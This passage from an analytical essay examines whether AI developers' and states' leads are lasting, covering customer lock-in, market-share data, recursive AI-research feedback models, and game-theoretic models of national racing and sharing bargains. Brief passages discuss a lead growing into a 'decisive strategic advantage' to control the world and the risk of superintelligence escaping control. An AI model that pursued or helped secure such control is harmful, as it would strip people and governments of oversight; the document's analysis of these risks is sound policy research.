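The first of these assets raises the questions about chips already discussed. Several of the others grow as a developer serves customers. A developer that runs a model for the public has to keep it available, protect users' data and handle complaints. Azoulay and colleagues think that established developers with a record of doing this may find it easier to satisfy regulators and win the public's trust. Strict safety rules could strengthen that advantage, much as Europe's privacy law increased concentration among providers of web services.

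A leak in 2023 gave some evidence on whether customers switch when the technology becomes openly available. A week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, someone posted the weights online. By the end of the year, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were based on Llama or one of two models derived from it. Yet customers continued to adopt the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the open models of the time were as good as GPT-4, so customers may have chosen the closed models for their quality.

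The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan whose model of the AI race appears above) agrees that methods will spread, but he is not convinced that the listed assets will be decisive. When the internet was new, he and many others expected the telephone companies to win because they owned the lines into people's homes. Google, which did not exist when regulators began to worry about those companies, won instead by solving the problem of finding anything useful online. Gans says he does not know what the equivalent problem will be in AI. If nobody knows, today's leader cannot count on its lead to secure the decisive asset, so being first now is worth less.

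### Learning from users

Of the six assets, data network effects are most clearly connected to being first. A developer that launches early gets users early, and their data may help it improve its model and attract more users. But Azoulay and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether this will favour large AI developers.

Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, explain when learning from customers keeps rivals out. The data must improve the product a lot, and additional data must keep improving it. A smart thermostat learns a household's preferences quickly, so a new competitor needs little data to do nearly as well. This helps explain why Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, now has strong competitors. A driver-assistance system, by contrast, may need only a moderate amount of driving data to reach 90% accuracy but far more to reach 99.99%, and it needs that higher accuracy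 to be safe enough for wide use. An AI model that works unsupervised in a hospital may be more like the driver-assistance system, and one that drafts emails more like the thermostat.

For user data to protect a leader, rivals must also have no other way to get the same benefit. Speech-recognition programs used to improve as they learned a particular user's voice. Researchers then used existing databases to train systems that could understand almost anyone, and many companies could offer the technology. In AI, rivals can get the benefit through distillation, by training their own model on the outputs of a stronger model that has already learned from its users.

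Data also loses its advantage if it goes out of date faster than the firm can learn from it. A firm with less data may gain more from each new customer, so it can afford to charge less or give its product away. According to Hagiu and Wright, a newcomer with a better algorithm may beat a firm that started with more data. Sharing methods could remove this opportunity, because the established firm would get the better algorithm too.

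Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning* that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in. One reason is that some learning helps only the user who supplied the data. A chatbot that remembers one person's projects becomes more useful to that person and gives them a reason to stay, but it doesn't become more attractive to anyone else.

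Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a similar effect in companies that build applications on someone else's model. In their model of the market, an application maker uses one developer's AI in the first period and may switch to a new rival's in the second. By using the first developer's AI, it learns how to adapt that AI more cheaply. The first developer chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, meaning the information, tools and rights it provides to people who adapt its AI. More openness encourages use, but some of what the developer releases also makes the rival's AI easier to adapt. If both charge the same fee in the second period, the application maker stays when

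*kQ ≥ η*

Here *Q* is how much it used the first developer's AI, *k* is how strongly that experience lowers its later costs, and η (eta) is the first developer's openness. With the fees and costs that Xu and colleagues use in one illustration, the developer's most profitable choices are:

| Strength of learning (*k*) | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Application maker in the second period |
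|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 1.5 | leaves |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | stays |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer is fully open and charges a high fee while it can. When learning is somewhat stronger, the developer shares less in order to keep the customer. When learning is stronger still, it charges a low fee, and the customer gains so much experience that it stays even though the developer is fairly open. A developer that releases a lot may therefore have given up on keeping its customers, or it may be confident that they will stay.

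If a law required full openness in the last case, the developer could no longer keep the customer, and its revenue over the two periods would fall from 9.0 to 7.8. So some kinds of openness can affect the asset part of the prize gap, *A*, by making it easier for customers to leave. Publishing training methods does not affect *A*. An application maker that wants to switch needs documentation, adaptation tools and compatible interfaces much more than the old model's training methods. Xu and colleagues also find that a customer is harder to keep when its experience carries over to other models.

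### Switching costs, brand and distribution

Switching away from the leader can be hard even if its model stops improving. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the example of chat histories and the personalisation built on them, which people cannot easily take to another provider. A business may also have to rewrite its instructions to the model and retest its software.

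A company's brand can help it keep its market position after rivals gain access to its technology. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the synthetic insulin market more than two decades after their formulation patents expired, because of brand, distribution and related assets. AI buyers who cannot easily judge a model themselves may similarly prefer a familiar brand.

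A company's existing products can also bring users to its AI. Google and Microsoft own web browsers, and Meta owns WhatsApp. Azoulay and colleagues expect that such companies could make their own AI the default in these products and improve its answers with a user's location or browsing history.

However, Google already owns the browser, as it does its chips, so neither gives it a reason to be first. The browser may make a lead less valuable to a start-up, because a large company that copies the start-up's product can offer the copy to its existing users on the same day. The customers a developer gains by being ahead do give it a reason to hurry.

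### How much a short lead can win

Suppose a developer earns 1 unit a month more than its rival while it leads, and the customers it wins during that time are worth another 20 units after the lead ends. A 12-month lead is then worth 32 units. If openness cuts the lead to four months and the developer still wins all those customers, the lead is worth 24 units, a quarter less. If no customers stayed after the lead ended, the same cut would reduce the lead's value from 12 units to 4, or by two thirds.

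But a shorter lead may also win fewer customers. If their later value shrinks in proportion to the lead, it falls from 20 to 6.7, and the whole prize again falls by two thirds. Lock-in therefore keeps the stakes high only if a short lead is enough to lock customers in.

| When customers commit to the leader | Value of a 12-month lead | Value of a 4-month lead | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 4 | 67% |
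| All within the first 4 months | 32 | 24 | 25% |
| Evenly over the first 6 months | 32 | 17.3 | 46% |
| Evenly over 12 months | 32 | 10.7 | 67% |
| Only after 6 months | 32 | 4 | 88% |

In the last row, customers wait to see whether the leader stays ahead before they commit. Openness then reduces the prize more than it would without lock-in, because the leader loses its advantage before any customer has signed.

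These differences can decide whether openness makes a race more or less intense. In the earlier example from Tullock's contest, where disclosure removes a fourfold advantage, effort drops only if the prize gap falls by more than 36%. Both developers would therefore race harder than before if the gap fell by 25%, and slightly less hard if it fell by 46%.

Most measured lags in AI are already well below 12 months. If customers commit evenly over the first four months and openness cuts a four-month lead to two, the prize falls by half, from 24 to 12. Customers' early commitment protected the prize when the lead fell from 12 months to four, but it gives no special protection here.

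### Whether customers have stayed

In older industries, being first often failed to secure customers. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. Early market leaders did much better, but on average they had entered 13 years after the pioneers. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *Appropriability strategies to capture value from innovation*, list internet examples, including AltaVista, which lost to Google, and MySpace, which lost to Facebook.

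Google and Facebook were not first in their markets but kept their users for a long time, so lock-in can be valuable to a later entrant. It benefits the firm that has the best product when customers choose one to stay with. If AI developers expect customers to make that choice soon, they have a strong reason to hurry, even though the history of pioneers suggests that an early release guarantees little.

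Business customers do not seem to have settled on a provider yet. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's share of what companies spend on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Yet only 11% of the teams buying these models changed provider in a year, and 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

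The market's growth can explain how shares changed so much when few customers left. Suppose a leader has 50% of a market worth 100, and the market grows to 300. If all the leader's customers stay and spend as much as before, but it wins no new ones, its share falls to 17%. Lock-in protects a leader's existing sales, but in a market that grows this fast, most future sales are still open to competition. Companies also tend to add a second AI provider without dropping the first, so a newcomer can make a sale without persuading anyone to leave.

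Revenue has shifted just as quickly. OpenAI looked unstoppable in the autumn of 2025 because of ChatGPT's head start, but it lost consumers to Google and then fell behind Anthropic in revenue from businesses, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, published in spring 2026. Anthropic had hoped to reach an annual revenue rate of $30 billion by the end of 2026 and did so eight months early, after its coding tool became popular. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users, although its coding model was catching up with Anthropic's.

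These changes suggest that a lead is worth a great deal while it lasts but much less once it ends. In the example, the 1 a month would be large compared with the 20, so a shorter lead would reduce the prize almost in proportion. Businesses also appear to be guarding against lock-in. Several executives told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. Most of the evidence here concerns businesses and software developers. Consumers may be less likely to switch, because they have habits, chat histories and less reason to compare products. ChatGPT already had 100 million weekly users in November 2023.

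*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines actual use instead of surveys. Much of its data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, so switching is easy. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of all use. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none had existed in February. The top company also changed, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each leading at some point in the year.

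Some users stayed loyal even here. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model drew users mainly from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on the use of other companies' models. But Anthropic had to keep releasing better models to keep those users. Over about two years, the price of using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold, so a developer could not have relied for long on revenue from customers it had won with GPT-4 alone.

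Demirer and colleagues also studied companies that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service. The share using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these companies still used one model for over 90% of their work. If companies choose developers in the same way, the second-best developer may get a contract but very little business from it. However, OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones Microsoft offered in this period, so many of these companies were probably choosing between two OpenAI models. We can therefore infer little from these figures about loyalty to one developer over another.

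Many customers choose closed models even when open-weight ones are much cheaper. On OpenRouter, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models that score equally well on benchmarks. Yet the open-weight share of use rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, and fell back to 25% by December. (Another count, cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts the closed models' share at about 80% between May and September, so the exact levels are uncertain.) Switching is easy on OpenRouter, so the difficulty of switching can explain only part of the preference for closed models. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers care about brand, privacy and customer support.

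By July 2026, the share of OpenRouter's traffic handled by closed models from the four leading American laboratories had fallen to 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, although their total use was still growing. But closed models cost more, averaging $1.86 per million tokens in 2025 compared with $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still held and open models handled all the remaining traffic, the four laboratories would receive about 71% of customers' spending.

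*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, likewise found that customers use cheap open models for large volumes of less valuable work and pay more for closed models for high-stakes work. A leader can therefore lose most of the volume and still collect most of the revenue, as long as its model remains the one customers trust with their most valuable work.

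## Small leads that grow when AI does AI research

A lead that ends after a few months may leave a developer with few lasting customers. But the lead may not end, because AI can help build its own successor. A better model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, a developer that is slightly ahead today could have much more capable models than its rivals in a year, even if those rivals are never more than three months behind.

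### When a three-month lead widens

The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation that recent models of this feedback tend to use:

*growth in A per month = k × A^f*

Here *A* measures the capability of a lab's AI, *k* sets the initial pace, and *f* is the strength of the feedback. If *f* is 0, better AI does not speed up research. If *f* is 1, doubling capability doubles the pace, so capability grows at a constant percentage rate. That rate rises over time if *f* is above 1 and falls if *f* is below 1.

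Suppose two labs each start with a capability of 1, which grows by about 5% in the first month, but one lab starts three months before the other. The table shows how much more capable the leader is than its rival at different times.

| Strength of feedback (*f*) | Leader's margin in month 3 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 18% | 38% | 150% |

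In every row, the rival reaches each level exactly three months after the leader because both labs follow the same path. The margin varies because the leader makes more progress in those three months in some rows than in others. The lag would change only if the labs differed in some other way. For example, it would lengthen if the leader had more chips, and therefore a higher *k*, and shorten if the rival copied the leader.

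When *f* is 2, capability becomes infinite in month 20. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Each round of feedback takes time, because a lab has to design and train a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and thinks labs very probably can't keep shortening it indefinitely. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, then settle at a high but steady percentage rate, until capability levels off near some limit.

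On that path, a three-month lead would widen and then shrink. At 5% growth a month, the leader is 16% ahead, and at 50% it is 3.4 times as capable as its rival. Once the leader gets close to the limit, the rival catches up. The lead might therefore be very large only briefly, and its value would depend on what the leader could do in that time.

A lag of the same length already covers more progress than it used to. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. A leader four months ahead can therefore handle tasks about twice as long as its rival can, compared with about 1.5 times as long at the old rate. So the roughly steady lag between open-weight and closed models does not show that the difference in capability is steady.

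Whether a lead is widening depends on how we measure it. Ord points out that chess programs improve at a steady pace on the usual rating scale, but exponentially if we measure their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If a model stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, the length of the tasks of that kind it can complete could become infinite. A rival that still made a few mistakes would then be infinitely far behind in task length but only slightly behind in error rate.

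### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder take control of the world. If a lead of a few months could grow into such an advantage, the race would be close to winner-take-all, however quickly rivals copy today's products. Ord also expects that faster AI research would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because being a few months behind would mean a larger gap in capability.

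Even a small chance that a lead becomes decisive can account for most of the prize gap. In the earlier example about customers, a four-month lead was worth 24, and openness that halved the lead reduced its value to 12. If the four-month lead also has a 5% chance of becoming decisive, and a decisive lead is worth 1,000, the expected prize gap is about 73, three times the original 24.

If openness halves the ordinary value of the lead but leaves the 5% chance of a decisive lead unchanged, the gap falls by only 16%, to 61. If openness also halves that chance, the gap falls by about half, to 37. The effect of publishing on the race therefore depends mostly on whether it makes a decisive lead less likely. Developers act on their own estimates of that chance, so those who believe a decisive lead is possible will race for it even if they are wrong.

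A lead in AI research might not become decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a very fast advance could give one state a decisive advantage, but it also describes objections. One is that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything, which gives a rival time to respond. Some analysts also expect any advantage to be brief because spies would steal the leader's advances. Espionage would then spread those advances much as publication would, even if the leader didn't want to share them.

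### What publishing would change

In Gan's scenario, a short delay in publishing could matter a lot because, at racing speed, half of the gain in capability comes in about the last three months of an 18-month period. Gan assumes that a given amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Research compute also grows throughout.

We can use Gan's equation to calculate how far behind a rival would be if it followed the same path a few months later. The table gives the difference as a percentage of the whole range of capability.

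| Leader's position | Rival three months behind | Rival one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 6% | 2% |
| Month 12 | 12% | 4% |
| Month 15 | 20% | 8% |
| Month 18 | 51% | 25% |

Suppose openness cuts the rival's lag from three months to one. The final difference in capability falls from 51% to 25%, but that is still larger than the difference a three-month lag would have produced in month 15. To keep the difference from growing, labs would have to publish faster and faster as research speeds up. These figures are only illustrative, but the same problem arises whenever progress accelerates.

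Even if the leader published its methods immediately, a rival would still need time for its own training run. If that takes three months, as in Epoch AI's illustration, the table's three-month column applies. AI may shorten training runs, but this would help the leader too.

Compute also limits what a lab can do with a published method. If a leader publishes the method behind its AI researcher, a rival with a tenth of the chips can build the same one but run only a tenth as many copies. This matters less while the leader keeps publishing, since the rival can read what the leader's copies discover. If the leader stops, the rival has to rely on what its own copies discover. Gan assumes that progress rises with the square root of research compute, so the rival would advance at about a third of the leader's pace. A small lab with human researchers can partly make up for having few chips by hiring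 well, but the number of AI researchers it can run depends directly on its chips.

Sharing findings could also make the fastest part of the race come sooner. If three equal labs shared everything and never repeated each other's work, each would in effect have three times the research compute and, under the same square-root rule, would progress about 73% faster. Gan's results for open labs leave out this gain because the shared frontier in that model moves with the labs' average effort. In practice, the faster progress from avoiding repeated work could offset some of the time that labs gain by racing less hard.

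### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

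Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* relies on ratings by the company's own models, so the exact share of work led by AI is uncertain. It also measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. A lab could hand a quarter of its research to AI and progress only a little faster if the remaining tasks took as long as before.

According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain.

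Measures of overall research speed show much smaller gains. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) cites Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said AI had significantly sped up its research but did not yet believe the speed had doubled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its output of code and experiments.

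If coding takes up a third of a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.4 times as fast, because the other two thirds take as long as before. Even if AI made coding instant, the project would go only 1.5 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, an eightfold increase implies that researchers are more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also warned that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

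### Whether compute will limit the speed-up

Those who expect compute to limit the speed-up argue that AI agents can write code and propose ideas almost without limit, but testing those ideas still requires chips. Experiments already use more of developers' compute than final training runs do. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. Anthropic accepts that the supply of chips and energy might be the main constraint.

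Small experiments are not always a good substitute for large ones. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. The goal was to close the gap between the weaker model's performance on its own and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

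Researchers at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have developed the case that AI could speed up research greatly even with a fixed stock of chips. One of their arguments is that AI can find ways to make AI cheaper to run, so that the same chips support more AI researchers. Ord sets out the mathematics of a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which the strength of the feedback is

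*f = 1 + λ − β*

The first term is 1 because better methods make all later research more productive. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in each other's way. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A lead therefore grows in percentage terms if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, *f* is 1.3 and the percentage lead grows. If the extra AI researchers mostly wait for the same chips, λ might be only 0.2. With the same β, *f* is then 0.7 and the percentage lead shrinks.

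Ord notes that this model may understate the possible speed-up, because it counts cheaper AI researchers but not smarter ones. However, Eth and Davidson, who modelled AI that shortens its own training, do not suggest that training could keep getting shorter indefinitely.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect than about its direction. In April 2026, Epoch AI called the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years. It added that labs with more compute could then pull further ahead, because they can run more of the best AI researchers. Overall research speed has risen only slightly despite an eightfold increase in code, which suggests that something is already holding research back. This could be compute, but it could also be human judgement or the time people need to review code, and AI may remove those two limits sooner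 than a shortage of compute.

If compute is the main limit on AI research, leads will grow more slowly and are less likely to become decisive, but publishing methods will do little to close them. If better methods can speed up research without more chips, publishing them immediately could remove much more of the leader's advantage. But in that case the leader would also have the most to gain by keeping its methods secret.

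Anthropic already guards information about how AI speeds up its research. It gave METR extensive access to write its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

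## What states race for

The law still protects a company that comes second in AI. The winner may take its customers but can't seize its offices, and the loser can buy the winner's product like anyone else. No court or police force protects states from one another in this way. If a rival gains much better weapons, or the power to cut other countries off from advanced AI, a state may have to do what the rival wants. Governments therefore compete to gain military power and the economic strength that pays for it, and to prevent rivals from coercing them.

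The last of these motives can account for most of a state's prize gap. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to develop a transformative AI. In one worked case, the winner gains 1 unit in every later period and the loser loses 4. The prize gap is 5, and four fifths of it is harm that each side wants to avoid. Two states could therefore race hard even if neither much wanted to lead. But if access to the method reduced the loser's harm from 4 to 1, the gap would fall from 5 to 2 without reducing the winner's gain.

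### Gains measured against a rival

Realists, a school of international relations scholars, doubt that the winner would see it that way. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states turn down deals that would make them richer if a partner would gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses the formula that Grieco proposed:

*value to a state = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)*

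Here *k* is how much the state minds a difference in gains. In Lieshout's example, a state would gain 25 from a deal and its partner 60. If *k* is 0.7, the deal is worth 0.5 to the state, so it barely accepts. If *k* is 0.8, the deal is worth −3 and the state refuses. Something similar could happen with a published AI method if one country has far more chips to use it with. The country with fewer chips would gain from the method and still feel worse off.

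The country that holds the secret has a stronger reason to object to sharing it. Suppose a leading state gets 100 and its rival 40 if the method stays secret, and both get 110 if the leader shares it. A leader that cares only about its own gain will share. If it also values being ahead, with *k* at 0.7, secrecy is worth 142 to it (100 plus 0.7 times its lead of 60), while sharing is worth 110. The leader will keep the secret at any *k* above one sixth.

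These preferences make a state unwilling to publish, but they don't stop publication from making the race less intense. Under Grieco's formula, a state that wins also enjoys its rival's loss, so it competes as if the prize gap were 1 + 2*k* times as large, or 2.4 times at *k* = 0.7. If disclosure halves the original gap, it halves the enlarged one too. States that care about position would race harder than firms both before and after disclosure, but their effort would fall by the same percentage.

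The two states might even agree in advance to share. If neither knows who will lead, each is equally likely to end up 60 ahead or 60 behind, so its average lead is zero. Secrecy is then worth an average of 70 to each state and sharing is worth 110, whatever the value of *k*. But once one state is ahead, nobody can make it keep the agreement.

Lieshout's main objection is that Grieco neglects what happens if there is no deal. A state facing certain destruction by an enemy will form an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. By the same reasoning, a country that expects a rival to shut it out of advanced AI should welcome a shared method, even if the rival uses that method better.

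*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) attributes states' concern with relative gains to their situation; they need not care about rank for its own sake. In Powell's account, a rival's larger gain matters when the rival could use it to attack, and cooperation becomes feasible when states would lose more than they gain by fighting. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The information made the Soviet arsenal safer for both countries without making it more useful for an attack.

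Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China extremely destructive. If that remains true, a Chinese or American lead in AI is mostly an economic matter, and sharing methods should be less frightening. But some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. The size of a state's prize gap depends heavily on who is right, which governments can only guess.

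The number of states matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that relative gains impede cooperation when there are two actors, and frontier AI is close to that case. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, argues that withholding trade from a rival can make the rival more threatening. A state that guards its AI methods to protect its position may so give its rival more reason to race.

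### If the first to arrive wins everything

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, and some people expect the first country to build it to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously but still argue against racing, because the United States might lose the race, frighten a nuclear-armed rival into war, or reach superintelligence first and fail to control it. A large prize gap is a good reason for a state to race only if it would keep the prize after winning.

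Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, put the choice into a simple game. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. When the other country is holding back, it pays to accelerate if

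*(0.5 − x) × G > c*

where *G* is the prize gap. Suppose that the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, that *x* is 0.3 and that *c* is 10. Accelerating alone is then worth 16 and costs 10, so both countries accelerate. If sharing raises the loser's payoff to 60, accelerating is worth only 8, and two countries that are holding back have no reason to stop doing so.

Sharing could also change *x*. If it brings the countries so close together that accelerating nearly always wins, *x* might fall to 0.1. Accelerating would then be worth 16 again, despite the smaller gap.

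Mutual restraint in this game is fragile because it depends on what each country believes about the other. If one country believes that the other is accelerating, it expects to incur the cost *c* whatever it does, so *c* has no effect on its decision, much like the size of the disaster in Tan's model. It then accelerates for any prize gap above zero. Reducing the gap can make mutual restraint stable, but each country still needs some way of knowing that the other is holding back. Abraham and colleagues therefore put a lot of weight on verification.

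They also consider a longer game in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. In the example, before methods are shared, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of arrival is 50% a round, the baseline pace must earn each country at least 6 more per round in ordinary benefits than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10%, a difference of about 0.7 is enough. So a government that thinks AGI is far away should care less about the prize for arriving first and more about the ordinary benefits of AI in the meantime.

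### If the advantage comes from using AI well

Abraham and colleagues give each country a single payoff that combines the benefits of inventing AGI and using it. Historians of technology and war often separate invention from use, and some find that use matters more.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether armed forces adopt a major innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far the organisation has to change. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but it mostly used them to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as their main striking force and gained more from them. A navy that knew how to build a carrier could still have the wrong officers, training and plans.

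Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in many industries and take decades to spread. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, the kind of new industry that people usually associate with rising powers. Ding argues that the United States nevertheless became the leading economy because it spread new methods of machine production across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

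If AI follows this pattern, keeping a method secret adds little to the prize gap. Suppose AI raises output by 10% in every part of the economy that adopts it. One country adopts it in another 4% of its economy each year, and a second country in another 2%. After ten years, output has risen by 4% in the first country and 2% in the second. If secrecy makes the second country start a year late, its output has risen by 1.8% instead. Publishing the method immediately would therefore reduce the gap from 2.2 percentage points to 2, or by about 9%.

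Openness would then shift the competition to adoption. Governments would compete to train engineers, supply electricity, build data centres for running models and persuade their armies to change. They would have less reason to rush the next model, because a few months' head start is small compared with the decades the technology takes to spread, and one more burst of effort wouldn't settle who wins. But they could still rush adoption, for example if an army put a system into service before testing it properly.

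This view applies less well to an AI that speeds up its own adoption. Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions in which people had to learn the new technology and rebuild factories around it. If AI could do much of that work, adoption might take years instead of decades, and a lead of several months would matter more. Horowitz's theory also partly supports racing to be first. An innovation that is expensive and disruptive to adopt spreads slowly, so the first country to master it can keep its advantage for longer, no matter how much its rivals have read about the method.

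### Sharing in return for restraint

So far, sharing has meant publishing openly. Stafford and Trager study a private bargain in which the leader shares some of its advances and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most powerful technology.

In the model, each state decides in every period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may be the one that creates transformative AI. It may also cause an accident that harms both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the technical lead stays the same. It keeps the last discovery for itself. If either state breaks the bargain, the race starts again and they never return to it.

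The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but it gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. The leader becomes certain to win, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is trying things for the first time.

A laggard that thinks ahead won't accept payment from the leader to stay out of the race. The leader would keep pulling ahead, and would stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to be a threat. Sharing technology avoids this problem in some cases because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

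Whether the two can agree depends on the size of the lead. In the case where the winner gains 1 and the loser pays 4, the model gives these results:

| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Would the laggard keep the bargain? | Would the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No |

The leader and the laggard can agree to share methods and avoid a race only when the lead is two discoveries. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader three or more ahead is so likely to win that it won't share to keep the laggard out. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough for the laggard to continue its research however far behind it falls. If they are worth less, a distant laggard gives up without an agreement, so a large lead is enough to prevent a race.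 If they are worth too much, no agreement is possible at any lead.

Raising the stakes can make a sharing bargain possible. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the bargain failed however large the lead was. The laggard was willing to concede, but the leader had so little to fear from a race that it wouldn't share. This reverses the usual argument for openness. The bargain leaves the final prize as large as before, and it works because the leader wants that prize enough to share its methods in return for a clear path to it.

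A leader that publishes everything can't also trade its discoveries for the laggard's restraint, because the laggard gets them whether or not it holds back.

The bargain can hold even if neither state sees everything the other does. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries but must hand over one at fixed intervals. The bargain holds in both versions for some parameter values. With secret research, it is more likely to hold if transformative AI is many periods away or accidents do great damage.

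Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within ten years. The final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now develop nuclear weapons, and nine have.

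It is hard to say how much of this restraint resulted from the help, because many countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance made recipients more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made countries less likely to do so. The bomb also already existed when the countries negotiated, so they could see what they were giving up. A government today would have to renounce a technology that nobody has built and that its rival says will decide the future.

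The model measures leads in discoveries, so we can't use it to determine whether an American lead of four or eight months is in the middle range. An agreement would also require China to accept second place in the most important technology, but China announced in 2017 that it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

### What American and Chinese policy suggests about the prize

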